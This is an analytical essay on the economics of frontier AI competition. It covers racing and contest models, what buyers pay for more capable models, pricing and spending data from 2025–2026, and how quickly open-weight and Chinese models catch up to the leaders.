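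Under Tullock's formula, three equal laboratories competing for a $1 trillion prize would each spend $222 billion when r is 1, using up two thirds of the prize in total. When r is 1.5, each would spend $333 billion, using up all of it. If the race is closer to an all-pay auction, their combined spending will equal the prize on average and will often exceed it. Heavy losses across the industry wouldn't prove that any laboratory had made a mistake, because each could have chosen sensibly given what the others were likely to spend.

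*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how two firms can push a technology too far even when each chooses sensibly. In its model, each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, but advancing the technology raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, they stop no later than a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit from each advance because it doesn't expect its rival's next advance to take some of that profit away. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, neither may ever stop.

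At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor also paused. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how long a similar race would take to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories would take 18 months, or 69 months under a common rule on how much computing each may devote to research. One laboratory slowing down alone would lengthen the period much less, because its rivals would slow down by less than it did.

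Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would put half of their computing into research. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether real laboratories are racing that hard. In the model, though, the race could slow without an agreement. If every laboratory published its capabilities findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

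The real race may not be an all-pay auction. Coming second still brings in a lot of revenue, as it does for OpenAI, and in Lazear and Rosen's condition only the gap between the two prizes drives effort. Laboratories that lose the race also don't lose everything they spent, since they can still use their chips to serve customers. These differences should reduce overspending, but laboratories still have an incentive to spend more when a rival does.

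The discouragement effect, in which a large lead gives rivals less reason to keep trying, may matter more. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) attributes the steep fall in the price of frontier-grade AI in 2025 to how evenly matched the United States and China were. It cites a 2005 study by Aghion and colleagues, who found that innovation among British firms peaked when competitors were neck and neck. Better chips and methods could also explain much of the fall in price. But if the theory is right, a laboratory that pulled well ahead would face less pressure to spend, and heavy spending by several laboratories would suggest that none of them has a decisive lead.

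## What do buyers pay for a better model?

In a single lawsuit, AI that is 10% more effective raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to no more than about 55%. A much smaller edge can matter more on a long task. The model in the earlier example, which gets each step right 99% of the time, completes 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes 61%, or 1.65 times as many.

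The effect grows with the length of the task. Over 10 steps, the two models succeed 90% and 95% of the time, a difference few buyers would notice. Over 500 steps, they succeed 0.7% and 8% of the time.

### Checking and retrying

Checking for mistakes during a task shrinks the gap. Suppose software catches nine in ten mistakes, and the model gets one retry at each step where a mistake is caught. The 99% model would then complete the 100-step task 90% of the time and the 99.5% model 95% of the time. The better model would finish only 6% more tasks, though the weaker one would still fail twice as often. A buyer who can cheaply redo a failed task will hardly care about the difference, but a buyer whose failures are expensive might.

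Sometimes a buyer can check the work only at the end, for example by running a program's tests, and has to repeat the whole task until an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, this takes an average of 2.7 attempts with the weaker model and 1.65 with the better one. If the tests are free to run, the better model is worth at most 65% more per attempt.

The better model is worth far more if an employee has to check each attempt. Suppose an attempt with the weaker model costs $1 and checking it takes $20 of someone's time. A finished task then costs about $57. The buyer could pay up to $14.75 per attempt for the better model, nearly 15 times the weaker model's price, without raising the cost of a finished task. The $20 corresponds to the concertgoer's evening in Rosen's price rule. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, similarly argues that work done with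 the most expensive tokens can cost the least.

How much this matters depends on how long agents work alone. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) looks at when American businesses use tokens. Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. If agents worked around the clock, token use wouldn't fall much at weekends. But Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The data don't rule out long tasks, since an agent could still work alone for several hours on a Tuesday. But if employees are usually around, they can catch mistakes before these ruin 100 steps of work, though their time makes this an expensive way to check.

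### What API buyers paid in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of what buyers pay. It uses prices and usage for hundreds of models from OpenRouter's website, with complete daily figures from January 2025, and records of which models firms used on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from July 2023 to June 2025. It measures capability with the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which combines eight tests in areas such as science, mathematics and coding into one score.

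In December 2025, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 4% higher. But capability alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in log price across 152 models. At nearly any score, the most expensive models cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest.

Price depended much more on whether a model was open-weight than on its score. Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score, or 87% cheaper after allowing for each model's age and maker. That discount is as large as the price difference associated with nearly 40 points on the index, on which the best model at the time scored a little over 70. Buyers of closed models were clearly paying for something besides a higher score.

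Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the closed models' premium. The index may miss real differences in capability, or buyers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or thinner customer support. If the index misses capability, the premium should disappear when rivals match the closed models' actual capability. If buyers are paying for trust and support, the premium could last longer than the capability lead.

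Despite the discount, open-weight models handled a minority of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. In the paper's data, their share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. This doesn't fit the claim in its introduction that the share was consistently below 30%.

Developers of closed models hardly changed their prices. In a typical week, price changes affected models accounting for 0.9% of closed-model tokens, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions also tended to launch at the previous version's price. Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers got the improvement at essentially no extra charge. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while rivals' models were barely affected. Anthropic seems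 to have used the better model to keep its customers, and perhaps to justify its existing price, rather than to charge more.

Buyers also pay for things other than capability. Dozens of companies host the same open-weight models. The parameters are identical, so the answers should in principle be the same, yet some hosts charge several times as much as others. Hosts that generate text faster tend to charge more.

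### Which work goes to the best models

Demand for capability varies a lot with the kind of work. In the month to early December 2025, the models people used for programming had an average score of 51, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Role-play, in which people chat with fictional characters, made up roughly 15% of tokens and also used models well below the frontier. Across all uses, nine in ten tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less.

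Prices varied even more. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The legal price is surprisingly low, since a small edge should be worth paying for in a lawsuit. But large law firms such as Freshfields deal with AI developers directly, so OpenRouter's legal customers are probably small companies building legal apps.

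Translation was also the most concentrated category, with an HHI approaching 8,000, while programming's was between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation on OpenRouter looks somewhat like the two-model example, in which the leader could take nearly the whole market and still earn little.

The data have several limits:

- OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens.
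- The Azure data cover mainly OpenAI's models and stop in June 2025.
- The index covers fewer than half of the models on OpenRouter, though those models produce 87% of the tokens.
- A point on the index may be worth more at one level than at another.
- The prices leave out discounts for cached text, which a model has already processed in an earlier call. Long agent sessions reuse a lot of text, so heavy users probably pay less than the prices suggest.

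Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third is also at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

### How buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, which is how many per cent more tokens people buy when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is above one and lowers it if elasticity is below one.

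Buyers' sensitivity to price is hard to estimate because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. A simple comparison across models gives an elasticity of only 0.55, since buyers who pay more for quality seem not to mind high prices. Comparing hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day gets around this problem. A host that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens, an elasticity of about 1.1. At that rate, a 10% price cut brings in 12% more tokens but only 1% more revenue. The true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5.

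Moving to a cheaper host is much easier than finding new uses for AI, so total demand should respond less to price than this, and the authors doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. They allow that demand may respond more over several years, as firms find more work for AI. Some of the measured sensitivity may not come from buyers, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly by price.

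The estimate doesn't show how many customers Anthropic would lose if it charged 10% more for Claude while OpenAI's prices stayed the same. That is the question that matters most for a leading developer, but closed models' prices change too rarely to provide much evidence. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and found, according to BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This probably understates buyers' sensitivity to price, for the same reason as the simple comparison that gave 0.55.

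### The price of a fixed capability and the price of the best

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score over time. They estimate that this price falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could correctly answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, which they calculate is a 725-fold fall.

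*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of a given level of performance fell at rates ranging from 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games up to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of useful work may have fallen less, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work and developers can train small models to do well on well-known kinds of test.

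The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It drops 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new level of performance only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down.

The price of GPT-4-level performance fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, yet Demirer and colleagues found that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid barely changed during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same period, the capability score of the model behind the median token rose from 30 to 44, so customers got better models at about the same price per token.

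The average price paid also began to fall in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that US businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 in early September, a drop of 41%. That is close to a threefold fall per year, which probably overstates the trend because March was the peak. Even this rate is far slower than the 13-fold fall in the price of a fixed capability.

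| What the price covers | How it changed |
|---|---|
| A fixed benchmark score | Fell about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye) |
| Successive Claude Sonnet models, 2025 | Almost unchanged (Demirer and colleagues) |
| The average token on OpenRouter, 2025 | Roughly flat (Demirer and colleagues) |
| The average token bought by US businesses, March to September 2026 | Fell 41% (Ramp) |

Ramp's figure reflects both the price cuts OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and a move by businesses to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September. Most of the growth in use went to standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude's Sonnet series. Some businesses told Ramp they had made a standard model the company-wide default because it was good enough and cost less.

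### What businesses spent in 2026

Ramp's spending figures come from card and bill payments by more than 70,000 businesses (TechInformed, 2026). They include subscriptions, coding agents, API tokens and rented chips. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October, monthly spending per employee was $16.32 at the median firm, $801 at the top 10% of firms, and $10,200 at the top 1%, more than 600 times the median.

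The top 1% of businesses account for about 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. Most of these customers are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Because they are alike, their budgets may well rise and fall together. A bad year for startup funding could cost both developers a lot of revenue even if their models kept improving.

Total AI spending rose 1.65% in October. Spending on tokens grew 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. Over about the same month, the average price per million tokens fell 21%. If these figures cover the same purchases, businesses used roughly 28% more tokens for almost the same money. A price elasticity of about one would produce this result, but some of the extra use would have happened without any price change, so the true elasticity is probably lower.

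Spending by the top 1% is much less steady than total spending. It was about $8,000 per employee in July, $7,200 in August and $10,200 in October. Ramp notes that the group is small, that the figures are revised as more payments come in, and that many engineers take August off. A change in a single month is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

Frontier models still take most of the money. Kharazian counts Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra as frontier models, and reports that they took 67.7% of spending in September and 69.5% in October. With 45% of tokens and about 68% of spending, a frontier token cost businesses about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average:

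(68/32) ÷ (45/55) ≈ 2.6.

This estimate of the capability premium is rough, because the token share comes from early September and the spending share from the whole month, and Ramp may draw them from different samples. It also compares frontier models with everything else, from last year's flagship to tiny models, so the premium over the next best model would be smaller.

OpenRouter's customers economise more. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week around the start of June 2026. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so at least that share of these tokens went to models below the frontier. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token has fallen by about 60% since March, as customers moved to cheap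 Chinese models.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on OpenRouter by spending, at about $25 million a month, but only about fourth by tokens, according to an April snapshot in Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026). YipitData (2026) found that developers on OpenRouter were moving quickly to cheaper models, while large companies buying through the big cloud services still strongly preferred frontier ones.

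Open-weight models account for little of the shift to cheaper AI among Ramp's customers. Only 6.4% of the businesses that spend on AI use them, and that figure is probably too high, because Ramp counts every business that pays a routing service such as OpenRouter, which also sells closed models. Most businesses that cut their AI costs seem to choose a cheaper model from the same few developers. Having the best model then brings in less money, but customers who choose a cheaper one may stay with the same developer.

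### Will coding users always pay for the best?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in the newsletter Interconnects (2026) that people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best model rather than settle for one that is good enough. Lambert thinks the agents clearly make these people more productive, and would personally pay $2,000 a month for today's tools. Lambert compares the choice to buying an iPhone over a cheaper Android phone that does the same job with more small annoyances. If models ever become as capable as users need, Lambert expects the closed labs to compete on speed and efficiency, where they benefit from designing the model, the software around it and the servers together.

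Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that a lack of intelligence seldom holds an organisation back, and that moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one adds little compared with redesigning the work, getting the right data and overcoming resistance. They point to the $27 billion that the United States began spending in 2009 to digitise hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors spend roughly half their day filling in those records and about a quarter with patients. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that coding may be an exception but call it a small part of the economy.

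The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Lambert's claim is about people who depend on coding agents. For most other work, Lambert expects businesses to choose an open-weight model good enough for the task and keep it, because redoing the setup for another model is expensive. Lambert also expects the total market for open-weight models to end up larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, with the profits spread over many companies.

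They differ more on price. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the price falls below what a buyer is willing to pay, because competition between similar models leaves most of the value with the buyer. Lambert's $2,000 is what coding agents as a whole are worth to one user, not what the seller of the best agent can charge. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $20,000 a month, and the best agent raises output by 50% and the next best by 45%. The agents are then worth $10,000 and $9,000 a month to the engineer's employer. If the second one costs $200 a month, the seller of the best one can charge at most $1,200, and the employer keeps at least $8,800.

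Even so, $1,200 is six times the rival's price, and an engineer with the best agent produces only about 3% more than one with the next best. So a buyer can keep most of the value, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect, and still pay a large premium for a small edge, as Lambert expects. The premium disappears if the rival closes the remaining five-point gap.

Spending data from 2026 support Lambert's claim about who pays for the best models. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and frontier models' share of spending rose slightly. Programming also used the most capable models in Demirer and colleagues' data. Coding may be a small part of the economy, but it is most of today's AI market, and developers need revenue from that market to pay for their next models.

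The claim that buyers always choose the best model is harder to defend. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast model that xAI released in late August 2025, displaced Anthropic's models as the most used among programmers on OpenRouter. Ramp's customers were slow to adopt Fable 5, the top model that Anthropic released in 2026. Kharazian adds in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that adoption was probably even lower than Ramp's figures suggest, because its sample leans towards technology companies. These cases suggest that at least some coding users will accept a weaker model if it is cheap or fast enough.

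The typical firm fits Garicano and Saa-Requejo's account better. The median firm spends $16 per employee a month on AI, less than a Claude Pro subscription for each of them would cost. These firms are unlikely to be holding back because the best model isn't quite good enough. But the cheap open-weight models that are supposed to hold down frontier prices haven't clearly done so among business customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses are sensitive to the cost of frontier AI, but found no visible loss of customers for OpenAI or Anthropic. The August price cuts came later, and competition between the two companies could explain them just as well as open-weight models could.

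Customer support teams' share of assigned AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because they were setting up chatbots. Kharazian expects this kind of work to use cheaper, faster models. If most growth in spending comes from such work, a small capability lead will matter to a shrinking part of the market.

Demand for the best model is also less certain in engineering than Lambert's argument implies, because the engineer who wants it usually isn't the one who pays for it. Ramp's engineering teams are using more AI, yet they spend less than they did at their summer peak. An employer can make a cheaper model the default even when its engineers would have paid for Fable.

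## How quickly do competitors catch up with the best model?

A slightly better model earns a premium only until a rival matches it, and how long that takes depends on the rival. In the spring of 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about two months of progress apart on a broad index of capability. The best open-weight models were between two and eight months behind, depending on who did the testing.

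### Months, points and votes

The simplest way to measure a gap is in time. If an open-weight model released in June performs as well as a closed model released in February, it lags by four months. This lag doesn't measure how much better the newest closed models are, which depends on how much closed models improved in those four months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, because a single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. According to Epoch AI, which publishes the index, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that pace, a two-point gap between models equals a little under two months of progress.

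The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), builds its index with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Because the method estimates both numbers from the results, it can compare models that took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

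A third measure is how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. Websites such as Chatbot Arena show people two anonymous answers to the same question and ask which is better, then turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A 30-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 54% of the time. Voters can judge a short answer quickly, but its style also influences them, and they can't see whether a model would finish ten hours of programming without a serious mistake.

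Even two measures of the same kind can disagree, because a gap looks small on tests that every good model passes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, deals with this by dividing the history of open models into eras and comparing models on the benchmarks that defined the frontier in each era.

### The leading closed laboratories

In May 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. The top three were within about two points of one another, but the plausible range for each score is roughly ten points wide, so we can't tell from these scores which of the three was ahead.

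Individual tests show much larger differences. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. Opus 4.8 led by 87% to 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported faults in existing software.

The lead also changes hands. Goldstein and Salib note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. But all four companies are American, and every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Over that period, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

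### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. By DeepSeek's own results, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier, similar in capability to the original GPT-5.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek model on its own cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not select the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its setup was correct. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, were not public.

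| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
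| Combined rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics tests, and better on all three mathematics benchmarks. It fell behind on the last three tests in the table. GPT-5.5's combined rating is 460 points higher than V4 Pro's, which means it would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. Each of the five fields counts equally, so hacking and puzzles make up two fifths of the rating even though each has only one benchmark. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. On the agent tests, CAISI gave every model the same token budget, but V4 Pro costs less than other models of similar ability, so a buyer could afford to let it work longer or try again.

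Evidence suggests that public tests understate how far followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on questions similar to those in a public test, or choose which scores to publish. However, outsiders can't check whether the questions in private tests are fair.

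### One model, six estimates

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of test can change estimates of how quickly competitors catch up. Zhipu described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of its hacking ability.

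| Who measured, and what | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, broad index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

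AISI's 70 short tasks test particular skills, and each model gets five attempts at each task. Its long test is a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 lagged further on the long test than on the short tasks, as we would expect if small differences in reliability add up over many steps. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also thinks its setup slightly understates what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

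A single release can also swing the estimates. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was widest, at almost ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the gap narrowest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 a month later.

### Is the gap closing?

Open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index since January 2026, up slightly from around three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The average gap in score was eight points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. One possible reason for the difference between four and seven months is that the frontier moves in jumps, so a follower can match a model from four months ago and still be far below one released last week.

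The gap in hacking ability has narrowed since 2025. AISI estimated it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK and US governments that month, found that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of its target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

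Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. That is a lag of four months, or five if we count to the publication of the weights. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used different tests and estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, was further behind.

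Competitors have therefore stayed several months behind whichever developer has the best model, neither catching up nor falling further behind. Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

### How followers catch up

Better methods make it cheaper to reach any given level of capability. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that the computing power needed to train a model of fixed quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. Capable models also become easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

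Followers can also read about many of those methods. DeepSeek published a technical report on V3 that put the cost of its training run at just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excludes the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figures also exclude research, and that other developers no longer have to repeat DeepSeek's research.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which expensive experiments failed. Their new employer can then skip those experiments without seeing the results. This transfer is hard to measure because neither company has any reason to disclose what the researcher passed on.

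Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. The stronger model's worked solutions give the weaker model examples of reasoning that it might otherwise find only through a lot of trial and error. The outputs are cheap. At $25 per million output tokens, a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $250,000. A model trained this way tends to approach its teacher's ability, so distillation works better for catching up than for overtaking. Followers also can't start until they have access to the stronger model.

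These routes help explain why American companies can't pull away despite their commanding lead in resources, a puzzle raised in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, while Anthropic earned roughly 160 times that in a single quarter of 2026. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 came about two months after GLM-5.2 and improved on it by 50% on the company's own coding benchmark. Zhipu said the model's new hacking skills emerged in post-training, when a developer refines a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

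### Goldstein and Salib's case for fast following

Goldstein and Salib argue that the AI industry is not a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

Training costs are small compared with the market. By one estimate, $1 billion of training and $5 billion of inference can bring in over $10 billion of revenue. That leaves $5 billion after inference costs, enough to pay for five such training runs. The market could therefore support up to five equal firms, though price competition would reduce that number.

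They also argue that the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. After one company built a line, a rival could soon build another for much less and compete on price. Their main example is that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek's V3, a much better model, cost about a twentieth as much.

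A slightly worse model costs much less to train than the best one. Capability rises as a power law of training compute, and doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If doubling takes 1,000 times as much, a developer could reach 90% of the leader's performance with 35% of its compute. If the developer also waited a year for better methods, it would need only about 12%, or $124 million if the leader's model cost $1 billion.

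Waiting lowers training costs less than the essay implies. It says that an equally good model is cheap to train six months later, but at the essay's own rate of improvement, costs fall by only about 40% in six months. V3 also came about 21 months after GPT-4, by which time the same trend would have cut GPT-4's cost to around $16 million. Reaching V3's $5 million took more than average progress, and the cost figures for the two models may not cover the same things. Followers who match a leader within six months on a small budget must be relying on distillation or published research, or accepting a slightly weaker model.

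The argument therefore depends on buyers accepting a model that is nearly as good. They probably will for translation, but for a 100-step task in which each mistake is expensive, a model with 90% of the leader's performance could be worth far less than 90% of the price. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for work that no open-weight model can do yet, but they expect this period to be short. Even a short period can be lucrative, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models. When competitors catch up quickly, a developer earns less from last year's model, but the same few companies can still earn a premium on each new one.

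They also assume that followers can get chips, that methods keep spreading between companies, and that the leader cannot use its model to improve its own methods much faster than everyone else. The essay deliberately leaves the chip market out of its analysis. The next section covers the last assumption.

### The "meek models" argument

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that the leader never stops outspending the follower. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary, two developers each start by spending $1,000 on training. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, while the other, the "meek" one, never spends more than $1,000.

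Every eight months, better algorithms double the effective computing that a dollar buys, and better hardware doubles it every two years. Together these give a developer with a flat budget about four times as much effective computing each year. The leader gets the same improvements and also increases its budget, so its effective computing grows about 14-fold a year and the ratio between the two keeps growing.

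The gap in quality, however, can narrow even when the leader spends far more. Quality here is measured by loss, or how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls towards a floor, and each further reduction takes more computing than the last. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing removes 30% of a model's avoidable errors, and that both models start with 100 errors. After three years, the low-budget "meek" model has about 53 left and the leader 29, a gap of 24. After ten years, they have about 12 and 2, a gap of 10. By then, the leader is spending about $366 million to stay ahead of a model that cost $1,000.

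The researchers conclude that users will find it harder over time to tell the two models apart. That follows if buyers care about the difference in the number of errors. But in this example, the ratio of errors grows. The meek model makes less than twice as many avoidable errors as the leader after three years and about seven times as many after ten, so the leader's advantage grows for a buyer whose work fails after a single mistake.

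The researchers recognise part of this problem. They say that in adversarial settings, such as competitive games, small differences in performance can have large effects, and a developer with fast-growing computing power might keep pulling away. This applies more to the law firms in the earlier contest examples than to a company translating its manuals. But even in adversarial settings, they expect returns to diminish as play approaches perfection.

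Their other main assumption is that models learn by imitating a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the result holds if models learn from synthetic data or from examples chosen during training, since such models could gain skills that people don't have. This is a serious limitation because much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. The brief reports that using more computing for each answer also brings diminishing returns, and that commercial models with fixed budgets for answering are converging, but it calls the data on convergence sparse.

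### What slows followers down

Followers need a lot of chips even when each training run is cheap, because they have to run many experiments and serve customers. Chinese developers have got around limits on buying Nvidia's chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in November 2026 that a new US rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

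The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If a developer is four months behind the frontier each time it releases a model, and it releases one every six months, it is seven months behind on average because the frontier advances between releases. If it releases one every year, it is ten months behind on average. Other developers could fill some of the gap. The rule took effect too late to have affected any of the test results above.

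In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but customers collecting training data are hard to distinguish from those using the models heavily for ordinary work.

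Sources disagree about how much a crackdown on distillation would matter. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a successful crackdown should widen the gap within a release or two.

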